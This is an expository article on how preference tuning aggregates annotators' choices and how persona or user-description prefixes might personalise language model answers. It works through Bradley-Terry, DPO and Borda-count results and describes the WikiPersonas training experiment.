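# Underspecified user preferences and persona prefixes in language model alignment

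## What a preference-trained model does not know about its user

In preference tuning, annotators compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train the language model to produce more responses like those chosen. This training pools the judgements of many annotators, but the finished model answers many other people, about whom it usually has no information beyond what they type. Researchers in personalised alignment try to supply the missing information, most simply by placing text about the user before the request.

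*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "Is coffee good for you?" to illustrate the problem. A few sentences about antioxidants and alertness are enough for a healthy, mildly curious user, but they omit the one thing a user with high blood pressure needs to hear. A more capable model could not tell these users apart either, because the request doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them. Similarly, a good answer to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" depends on how much biology the reader knows, and a good answer to "What book should I read next?" depends on the reader's taste.

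### How preference tuning works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference tuning covers much of what no program can check, especially style and qualities that people notice but struggle to define. Lambert's example is a user who panics about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides and get some sleep, while another begins with sympathy. Neither reply is wrong, and some people might want the first.

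The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one, $y_w$, as preferred to the other, $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Nobody can compare every possible pair, so developers train a second network on the choices they have. This is the reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a score $r(x,y)$. To train it they need a rule that connects scores with choices. A popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

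$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a cheerful answer about coffee scores 2 and an answer that warns about blood pressure scores 1, the probability that an annotator prefers the cheerful one is $\sigma(2 - 1)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

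Developers train the reward model by running this calculation backwards. They adjust the model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If 73 of 100 annotators picked the cheerful answer, the fitted model scores it about one point above the warning. The gap would be the same whether all 100 annotators were unsure but leaned slightly towards the cheerful answer, or 73 healthy annotators were sure of it and 27 with high blood pressure were just as sure of the warning.

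With a reward model in hand, developers tune the language model itself by reinforcement learning, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are no longer reliable.

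Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and estimating it is expensive. Solving for the reward gives

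$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

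Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a single score. All these formulas include the prompt and the response, but none includes a variable for the person who chose between the responses or the person who will later use the model.

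### Three meanings of underspecification

Researchers use the word underspecification for several gaps of this kind, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The training data does not record who made each judgement or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that influenced a judgement but is not available to the model trained on it. They prove that standard training with hidden context combines annotators' preferences according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An annotator's identity is the clearest example of hidden context, because developers pool the choices anonymously. The reason for a choice is also hidden. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points to a well-known dataset in which each pair consists of two replies to the same Reddit post. The replies may have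 little else in common, so someone could have chosen one for its accuracy, length or humour. Pairs that differ in only one respect would make the reason clearer, but would still not identify who made the choice.

The data also reflects the preferences of people other than the annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) identifies three groups whose preferences OpenAI's models were aligned to: the labellers OpenAI hired; its researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled the edge cases; and the customers whose prompts made up the training data. The paper notes that those customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

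Malaviya and colleagues divide what a request can leave out into attributes of the user (such as expertise, age group, location, profession and political views) and the scope of the query (level of detail, format, length, purpose and intended audience). Some requests are unanswerable without the missing information, such as "What is the best team in the league?", which doesn't name a league. Others can be answered, but the right answer depends on the reader. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a research agent can respond to an underspecified request. It can ask a clarifying question, state an assumption and proceed, or answer as if nothing were missing. If text about the user, such as an earlier conversation, already answers the clarifying question, the model doesn't need to ask or assume.

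The word "underspecified" also has an older, more general use in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data that the developers kept aside for testing. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, such as $a + b = 10$, which does not determine $a$. Models with equal test scores can still behave differently in use, and something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one the developers get. Training on unsuitable data is a different problem, because one would expect it to give every model the same defect.

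Preference tuning can produce ties of this sort. If the answers that annotators liked were both longer and more informative than the rest, then a reward model that scores length and one that scores information fit the choices about equally well, but they disagree about long answers that contain little information. Some ties are harmless. For example, Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the trained model. A tie is harmful when the tied models would treat the woman with high blood pressure differently.

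Preference data is underspecified when it doesn't show whose preferences, or which preferences, a model should serve, so that several different behaviours fit the data equally well. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), a study that uses the presumed preferences of famous people, treats text about the user as a remedy because it supplies the criterion missing from the preference pair.

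### Putting the user into the objective

Tang and colleagues write the ordinary aim of preference tuning as

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\; \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

and the personalised aim as

$$\arg\max_{\pi_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D_p}\; \pi(y_w \mid x, p).$$

The first line describes the model that gives the preferred response the highest average probability, given the prompt, over the pooled dataset $D$. In the second line, $p$ is information about a person, such as earlier conversations or demographic facts, and $D_p$ is that person's own preference pairs. Both lines are shorthand, because training uses the DPO loss, which also takes the rejected response into account and has $p$ beside $x$ in every term.

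The most important change is that two people's conflicting preferences no longer have to give the model contradictory training signals. In the pooled dataset, a pair in which the cheerful coffee answer wins and a pair in which the warning wins push the model in opposite directions on the same input. Once $p$ is part of the input, the inputs differ and the model can learn both preferences. The Bradley-Terry score becomes $r(x,y,p)$. If the 73 and the 27 annotators in the example really were two camps, and $p$ includes their blood pressure, the single gap of one point can split into a large gap in favour of the cheerful answer for one camp and a large gap against it for the other.

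The notation $\pi_p$ does not specify whether each person gets a separate model. A developer can train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for every user, but this requires enough preference pairs from each of them, which a new user has not yet provided. Alternatively, the developer can train one model on everyone's pairs and use $p$ to distinguish between users, so a new user needs only a $p$. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether they act during training, act when the model answers, or work through a model of the user.

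None of this guarantees that $p$ is true or relevant to the question. If ten thousand people share the description $p$, a model can learn at most how preferences vary among them. It still cannot tell which of them is asking, so the original difficulty remains on a smaller scale. And if $p$ is a list of the user's favourite films, it doesn't help the model answer the coffee question.

### What a prefix can contain

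When $p$ is text placed before the request, it is a prefix. A language model writes its response one word or part of a word at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability that depends on all the text so far. That text includes the lines about the user, so they can shift the probabilities from the first word of the answer onwards without changing the model's weights. If "The user has high blood pressure" comes before the coffee question, the model is more likely to write a sentence about caffeine and blood pressure.

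A developer can add such lines to any model's input, which is ordinary prompting. The developer can also include them during preference tuning, so that every training pair comes with the prefix of the person who made the choice. The model can then learn how people with different prefixes choose.

Prefixes differ a good deal in what they leave to the model:

| Type of prefix | Example line | What the model gets |
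|---|---|---|
| Identifier tag | User 4817 | A label that separates this user from others, with no information about the person |
| Demographic profile | Woman, 58, left school at 18, lives in Leeds | Facts from which the model has to guess at preferences |
| Example choices | Asked how to sleep better, the user preferred two plain sentences to a full evening routine | Direct evidence of preference, on other topics |
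| Past conversation | After an explanation of quantum computing, the user objected that it was too theoretical | Reactions in context, among much that is irrelevant |
| Inferred description | The user probably wants short, practical answers and worries about her heart | A model's conclusions, right or wrong |
| Stored memory | Has high blood pressure (mentioned in March) | Selected facts, which may be out of date |

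An identifier tag is useful only to a model that has already trained on that user's choices, since the tag means nothing by itself. Similarly, a name helps when the model's training text contained a lot about the person, which is rarely true of people who aren't famous.

Example choices and past conversations are passive prefixes, meaning raw evidence from which the model must infer the user's preferences while it answers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for an explanation of quantum computing, receives one about superposition and entanglement, and complains that it is too theoretical. The user does not say whether they want shorter answers, everyday comparisons, or code. The model has to guess, and it has to guess again with every new request.

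With an active prefix, a model first infers the user's background and preferences from the evidence and writes a description of them, which the system then places before later requests. In Tang and colleagues' version, the evidence is a handful of the user's questions and preferred responses, and the description is two paragraphs long. A user could read and correct such a description, which is hardly practical with a long record of conversations. However, the prefix presents any mistaken inference as fact, and the model that answers may not have the evidence that would expose the mistake. Stored memory counts as an active prefix only if the system keeps its conclusions from the user's statements rather than the statements themselves.

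A model can receive information about a user as numbers instead of text. A separate network computes these numbers, called a learned user embedding, from the person's preference pairs and passes them to the model as an additional input. Tang and colleagues include one such method, VPL, by Poddar and colleagues, which trains a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that learns to compress its input into a short code. An embedding takes up little room and may capture regularities that nobody would think to write down. But neither the user nor the developer can read it, so an error about the person is hard to notice and harder to fix.

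### A user persona and an assigned persona

Much of the research on prefixes uses the word "persona" for two different things. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whose persona it is. In role-playing, the model is given an assigned persona and must act as, for example, a doctor, a game character or a voter from a certain region. In personalisation, the model is given a user persona, which describes the user, and must meet that user's needs.

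A prompt that assigns the model a persona can look almost identical to one that describes the user, but the two call for different behavior. "You are a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure" assigns a persona, while "The user is a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure" describes the person the model is answering. Suppose many people who fit a certain description believe that coffee cures all headaches. A model that plays such a person well will repeat the belief, but one that answers such a person well will probably correct or at least qualify it. An answer that simply repeated the belief would fail, even if it portrayed the person accurately.

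For this reason, results about one kind of persona do not carry over directly to the other. If a model imitates a 58-year-old woman crudely, that is some evidence that it represents such women crudely, which could also affect the answers she gets as a user. It might not affect them if, for instance, she asks a factual question and the model rightly ignores her age. Some experiments fall between the two kinds. Tang and colleagues have a model predict which of two responses a particular person would prefer, so it neither speaks as the person nor helps them. A model may predict these choices well and still use the same description poorly as an assistant.

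## What theory says about averaging over unknown users

Preference tuning gives each response one score, even when the annotators who compared the responses wanted different things. The score is therefore a compromise between their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues derived which compromise training produces. They write the utility of a response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, such as who the annotator was. Because $z$ can also represent the random error in a hurried judgement, the same mathematics covers disagreement between people and inconsistency in one person.

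In each context the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The reward model trains on the picks alone, so all it can learn about two responses is how often one beats the other:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_{z}\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. This number reflects how many people prefer $a$, but not how much they prefer it.

### Why training reproduces the Borda count

The Borda count of a response $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over all alternatives $b$, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $a$ to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

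The proof is short. Training stops improving when the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score $\hat r(a)$ is zero, and for the Bradley-Terry loss this means

$$\sum_{c} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c} p(a,c) \quad \text{for every response } a.$$

The right side is the number of wins that $a$ actually has against the alternatives, and the left side is the number that the fitted scores predict. There are usually far more pairs than scores, so the model can't match every comparison, but it does match each response's total. The left side rises with $\hat r(a)$ by the same formula for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. They assumed that all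 the choices came from one set of scores, in which case the Borda order is the correct order.

With hidden context, the Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two agree if hidden context makes each response's utility vary around its average independently of the others and with the same distribution. Random slips of attention plausibly meet this condition, but differences between people often don't, because a group may care intensely about one response and hardly at all about the others.

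### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot for college applicants. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and most users are well off. Suppose that 80% have high incomes, and take the following utilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Response | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
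|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

On average, users are better off with the grant information. But the reward model fits the 80:20 split by scoring the other content higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 points, so the tuned chatbot learns to leave the grant information out. The training data would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student instead of 10.

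*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best achievable average utility by the trained model's average utility. For a chatbot that always gives the other content, this ratio is 2/0.8, or 2.5. A chatbot that knew which kind of student was asking could average $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$, which is better than either fixed answer.

A second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that preference tuning doesn't always follow the majority either. Response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, response $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and response $c$ is worth 2 to everybody. Response $a$ has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$), and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. But the learned reward ranks $b$ first, because 90% of people prefer $b$ to $c$, which raises its Borda count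 to 0.60, against 0.57 for $a$.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone values $a$ at 0, while half of the annotators value $b$ at 3 and the other half at −1. Then $b$ is better on average. If the two halves instead value $b$ at 1 and −3, $a$ is better on average. The annotators split evenly in both cases, so the comparisons are identical, and any algorithm that uses only comparisons must get one of the cases wrong.

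Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that losing the intensity of preferences can do harm even when people don't disagree. They treat requests the model can't tell apart as voters, and its available strategies for answering as candidates. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective for which the trained model is worse than the best attainable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often such objectives arise.

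### Compromise answers and the choice of alternatives

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and gives an example in which DPO favours an answer that nobody strongly wants. In the example, three types of user are equally common. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones (4/3 against 1). But under the Bradley-Terry rule, a random annotator prefers medium to each of them with probability 0.503, so DPO ranks medium first. The resulting difference in reward is tiny, but later training can magnify it.

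The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the samples reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. They looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using the answers of groups with different political leanings to estimate each group's rewards. For 306 of 1,519 questions, some change in how the answer options are sampled would change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the option ranked first. The survey questions have a few fixed options, but language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of copies in the sample can affect the learned rewards in the same way.

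### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, is a way of finding out where hidden context matters. The reward model gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version it outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

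where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed utility levels. A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a wide distribution. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves account for. The remainder, $1 - r^2$, is their estimate of the share due to hidden context.

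They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The harmlessness pairs mostly had provocative prompts, so a reward model could often infer which standard applied. To hide the standard better, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture reflected the conflict between the standards, even though the method had no information about which standard lay behind each label.

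The distributions also helped with scoring responses. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts tested (requests written to get round a model's safety training). The researchers then used the version with ten levels to score each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises responses that divide the annotators. The rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

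Adding a constant to the mean of every utility distribution, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Neither change affects $r^2$, because it is a ratio. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone therefore can't determine the level or scale of the distributions. They propose adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. Another problem is that the formula treats the utilities of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. In the Pell Grant example, the two utilities are perfectly opposed.

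A split vote doesn't necessarily mean that people differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that annotators with no real preference pick a response only because the form requires one. Even when people do differ, a wide distribution doesn't show who holds which view, and a model needs that information to answer a particular user well.

### What information about annotators makes possible

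Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model that can't tell which type of user is asking should aim for the highest average reward across types. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices. But it could change the outcome of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type", because a different type might become the worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards avoids this problem, and the plain average is the weighted sum that counts everybody equally. They acknowledge that a policymaker might have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

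Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, Shirali and colleagues assume that people choose with some randomness, and that they choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. If the students in the Pell Grant example followed the Bradley-Terry rule, low-income students would choose the other content only about once in 22,000 comparisons, while high-income students would choose it 73% of the time. The data therefore contains some information about how strong preferences are, provided that somebody can sort the choices by type. In the pooled data, the two rates merge into a 58% preference for the other content, which many other mixtures of students could have produced. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Even when the types are known, inferring the strength of preferences requires assuming that consistency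 measures how much is at stake for a person, and a student who barely understands the grant might choose erratically and still need it badly.

Response time, like an annotator's identity, can provide this information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a person as accumulating evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. Response times can therefore be used to estimate the population's average preference without any record of who made each choice.

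Shirali and colleagues find that a little information about annotators already helps. It is enough to know that two comparisons came from the same person. Suppose annotators split evenly over two responses. If they are all indifferent, someone who faces the choice twice will pick the first response both times with probability 0.25. If they form two firm camps, the probability is close to 0.5. Joint choices like these make it possible to estimate how much the reward gap $\Delta$ between two responses varies across types, which is the quantity missing from ordinary DPO:

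$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The left side is the share of annotators who prefer one response, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. DPO in effect uses only the first term on the right. Adding the other term brings the model closer to the best single policy, but the model still does not reach it.

To get all the way, Shirali and colleagues consider a much richer dataset, in which one member of every type labels every pair. They use only the pairs on which all the types agree. If $\Delta_k$ is the gap for type $k$ in favour of $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry rule gives

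$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all types prefer } y_2)}{\Pr(\text{all types prefer } y_1)} = \prod_k \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = e^{\sum_k \Delta_k}.$$

The odds among unanimous pairs therefore depend on the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. A rescaled version of DPO trained only on these pairs is consistent, meaning it converges on the best single policy as the data grows.

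Using only the pairs on which all types agree wastes a great deal of data. If five of ten types lean one way by a gap of 2 and the other five lean the opposite way by the same gap, all ten would agree on only about one pair in 39,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods that, like DPO, train the language model directly on the comparisons. With more than three types, any such method whose loss is consistent, meaning that it converges on the right answer, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use all the data and still converge on the right answer by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, relabeling the data with the averages and then running DPO. This requires training and storing a model for every type.

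They also tried the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B, with three types of simulated annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward was 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. However, the researchers got the unanimous labels by sampling the simulated annotators repeatedly until they agreed. The comparison therefore shows that the method works once it has the data, but not what it would cost to collect that data from people.

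### How varied the training users must be

A personalised model doesn't need one policy for everybody, but it still has to learn from a limited set of people what users can differ about. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when this works. In his model, all users share a set of features $\phi(x,a)$ that describe a response $a$ to a request $x$, and each user $i$ has a list of coefficients $\lambda_i$ that says how much each feature matters to that person:

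$$R_i(x,a) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,a).$$

The system learns both the features and the coefficients from choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model of this sort, in which a new annotator needs only a short list of weights. Once the shared part of the model has been learned, very few comparisons are enough to fit those weights.

Kang's condition is that the users' coefficients must together cover every direction in which an error about the features could change somebody's best answer. Suppose there are two features, brevity and technical depth, and three training users with coefficients (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). They disagree about brevity, but none of them cares about technical depth. The system could confuse technical depth with the mere presence of numbers and still predict every choice these users make. When someone with coefficients (0, 1) arrives, it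 will offer answers full of figures. A thousand more users like the original three wouldn't reveal the mistake, while a few who care about technical depth would. If all the candidate answers were equally technical, the mistake would be harmless, and for this reason the condition covers only directions that can affect the best answer. (Kang's theorems concern a fixed set of users, so the newcomer illustrates the idea rather than applying the result.)

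Kang measures how fast the system learns by adding up the reward users lose over time because its top-ranked answer isn't their best one. If the diversity condition holds, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If it fails, the total for any learner in a broad class can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, a rate at which each tenfold increase in use adds about the same amount of loss.

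These results rest on strong assumptions. Each user's best answer must beat every other answer by a fixed minimum margin. Near-paraphrases don't meet this requirement unless they are counted as the same answer, as Kang in effect proposes. His parallel theorem for data collected in advance assumes this margin and a technical condition on the range of possible models but, as stated, does not assume user diversity, so it is hard to tell how much the diversity condition adds to the others. The evidence beyond the proofs is a simulation. In its online runs, with ten users and ten features, the total loss levelled off as predicted, but the diversity condition held, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when that condition fails.

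Kang's coefficients also differ from text prefixes. The system fits each user's coefficients to that user's choices, and they have a fixed place in the reward formula. With a prefix, the language model has to infer an equivalent of $\lambda_i$ from words.

### A prefix as evidence about the user

One can describe what an ideal reader would do with a prefix without assuming any particular form for the reward. Let $t$ be a type of user and $p$ the prefix. By Bayes' rule,

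$$P(t \mid p) = \frac{P(p \mid t)\,P(t)}{\sum_{t'} P(p \mid t')\,P(t')}.$$

$P(t)$ is the probability that a user is of type $t$ before one reads the prefix, and $P(p \mid t)$ is the probability that a user of that type would write prefix $p$. The prefix changes the estimate of the user's type only if some types are more likely than others to write it, however much it reveals about the person in other respects.

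Take a group of people who share some demographic label, of whom 70% prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. (The example and its figures are a calculation made for illustration and come from no study.) If the prefix contains only the label, the best guess is brevity for everyone, and it is wrong for 30% of them. Now suppose the prefix also contains two past choices, and that each choice matches the person's real preference 80% of the time, independently of the other. A member of the group has chosen the detailed answer both times. The odds in favour of brevity started at 70 to 30. Someone who prefers brevity picks detail with probability 0.2 and someone who prefers detail does so with probability 0.8, so each choice divides the odds by four:

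$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{7}{48}.$$

The probability that this person prefers brevity has fallen from 0.70 to 7/55, or about 0.13. A single choice would have lowered it to 0.37, which is enough to reverse the best guess.

Across the whole group, two such choices would cut the share of people who get the wrong kind of answer from 30% to 13.6%. Someone who prefers detail would still get a brief answer 36% of the time, while someone who prefers brevity would get a detailed one only 4% of the time. The gap arises because one choice for detail and one for brevity cancel out, and the answer then follows the majority preference in the group. Even a perfectly rational reader of prefixes would therefore serve the minority within a group less well when the evidence about individuals is thin.

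A reader who exaggerates what the label means does worse. If the reader starts from a 95% probability of brevity instead of 70%, the same two choices for detail lower it only to 54%, and the person still gets a brief answer. In probabilistic terms, this is stereotyping, because the reader gives the group so much weight that evidence about the individual can't overcome it. How strongly real models are pulled towards group averages has to be measured.

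The calculation also depends on an accurate estimate of how reliable the choices are. If they concerned recipes and the present request is about medication, each might match the relevant preference only 60% of the time, and two of them would lower the probability of brevity only to 0.51. If the two choices were effectively one piece of evidence, such as two answers given on the same hurried afternoon, counting them separately would overstate the evidence for detail. And if an active prefix reduces the two choices to "prefers detailed answers", it omits the remaining 13% chance that the user prefers brevity.

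The best response depends on the stakes as well as the user's inferred type. With the utilities in the Pell Grant example, the grant information is the better response whenever the probability that the student has a low income is above 1/11, or about 9%. A prefix that lowers this probability from 20% to 12% shouldn't change the response. But a model trained on comparisons hasn't learned the stakes. If developers put prefixes into the training data, the Borda theorem applies again within each group of people who share a prefix. Among students with a 12% chance of a low income, the other content still wins 88% of the comparisons.

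### From the proofs to real models

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on only a few responses to each prompt, and they use one network for all prompts, so training on one prompt affects the scores on others. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe the result as the ideal case that real training approximates. They also note that many developers take a majority vote among annotators before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the earlier example with three responses, Copeland's rule would put $a$ first instead of $b$.

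The theorem applies even less directly to the tuned language model. Tuning reweights the original model's probabilities, so a response with the highest Borda count can remain rare if the original model almost never produced it.

Several of the negative results show only that a bad case exists. They rule out a general guarantee for anonymous comparisons, but they don't show how large the loss is for the users of a particular assistant. That loss depends on how far those users differ and how much those differences matter to them, and comparisons alone don't reveal how much they matter.

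None of the theorems covers a language model that reads a description of its user. The Bayesian calculation is correct for stated probabilities, but a language model must learn the probabilities in training, and the proofs don't guarantee that it will. The model might treat two past choices as decisive, ignore them, or take them as a sign of something else, such as the user's education.

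## A training experiment comparing example prefixes with written descriptions

Tang and colleagues tested whether a real language model can learn to treat a prefix as evidence about its user. They compared several kinds of prefix, from a bare label to a two-paragraph description. They mainly wanted to know whether an active prefix, in which a model has already written down what it infers about the user, works better than a passive one made of raw examples.

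The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *WikiPersonas*, was revised in September, and became a workshop poster in November under the title *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* The workshop's organisers, Silva, Magister and colleagues (2025), use "active" differently. In the proceedings, *Tailoring AI*, they call personalisation active when the user directs it and passive when the model learns by observing the user. Both prefixes that Tang and colleagues compare would count as passive in that sense, since the user writes neither.

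### Fifty famous people

This kind of experiment needs many preference pairs from each person, and independent information about the person to check an inferred description against. PRISM, a collection of conversations with participants from many countries, has at most six pairs per person, which Tang and colleagues consider too few for training. *PERSONA*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues, provides a far larger dataset generated from US census data, with 1,586 synthetic people and 3,868 prompts. But synthetic people have no preferences outside the dataset, so nobody can check a description of them against anything else. Tang and colleagues chose famous people because much about their lives and opinions is public.

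With GPT-4's help, they drew up 11 axes on which people's preferences differ, such as diet and politics. GPT-4 then proposed up to five categories for each axis and a famous person for each category. Bernie Sanders, for example, represents "liberal" on the politics axis. The resulting list has 50 people, each of whom differs in some definable way from at least one other.

GPT-4 also wrote two sets of questions. Personal questions are those a particular person might ask an assistant, given their background and interests. Divergent questions are those everybody on an axis might ask while hoping for different answers. An invented example for the diet axis is "What should I cook for my guests?" Each person has 100 questions of each type, half for training and half for testing. This gives 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs per person, or 5,000 of each in the whole dataset.

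The responses came from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters that had already been trained with DPO on general preference data. The researchers didn't give the model the person's identity, because a developer collecting responses for new users wouldn't know who they are. Ordinary sampling produced responses with similar content, so the researchers prompted the model to consider how users might expect different answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped the similar ones, and kept four that a general-purpose reward model rated about equally. Without the filter for equal ratings, a model could have learned to pick the response that was better for everyone and ignore the user.

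GPT-4 labelled the data by standing in for each person and picking a favourite from the four responses in three rounds of pairwise comparison. People on the same axis have the same divergent questions and responses, so a response that wins for one person can lose for another.

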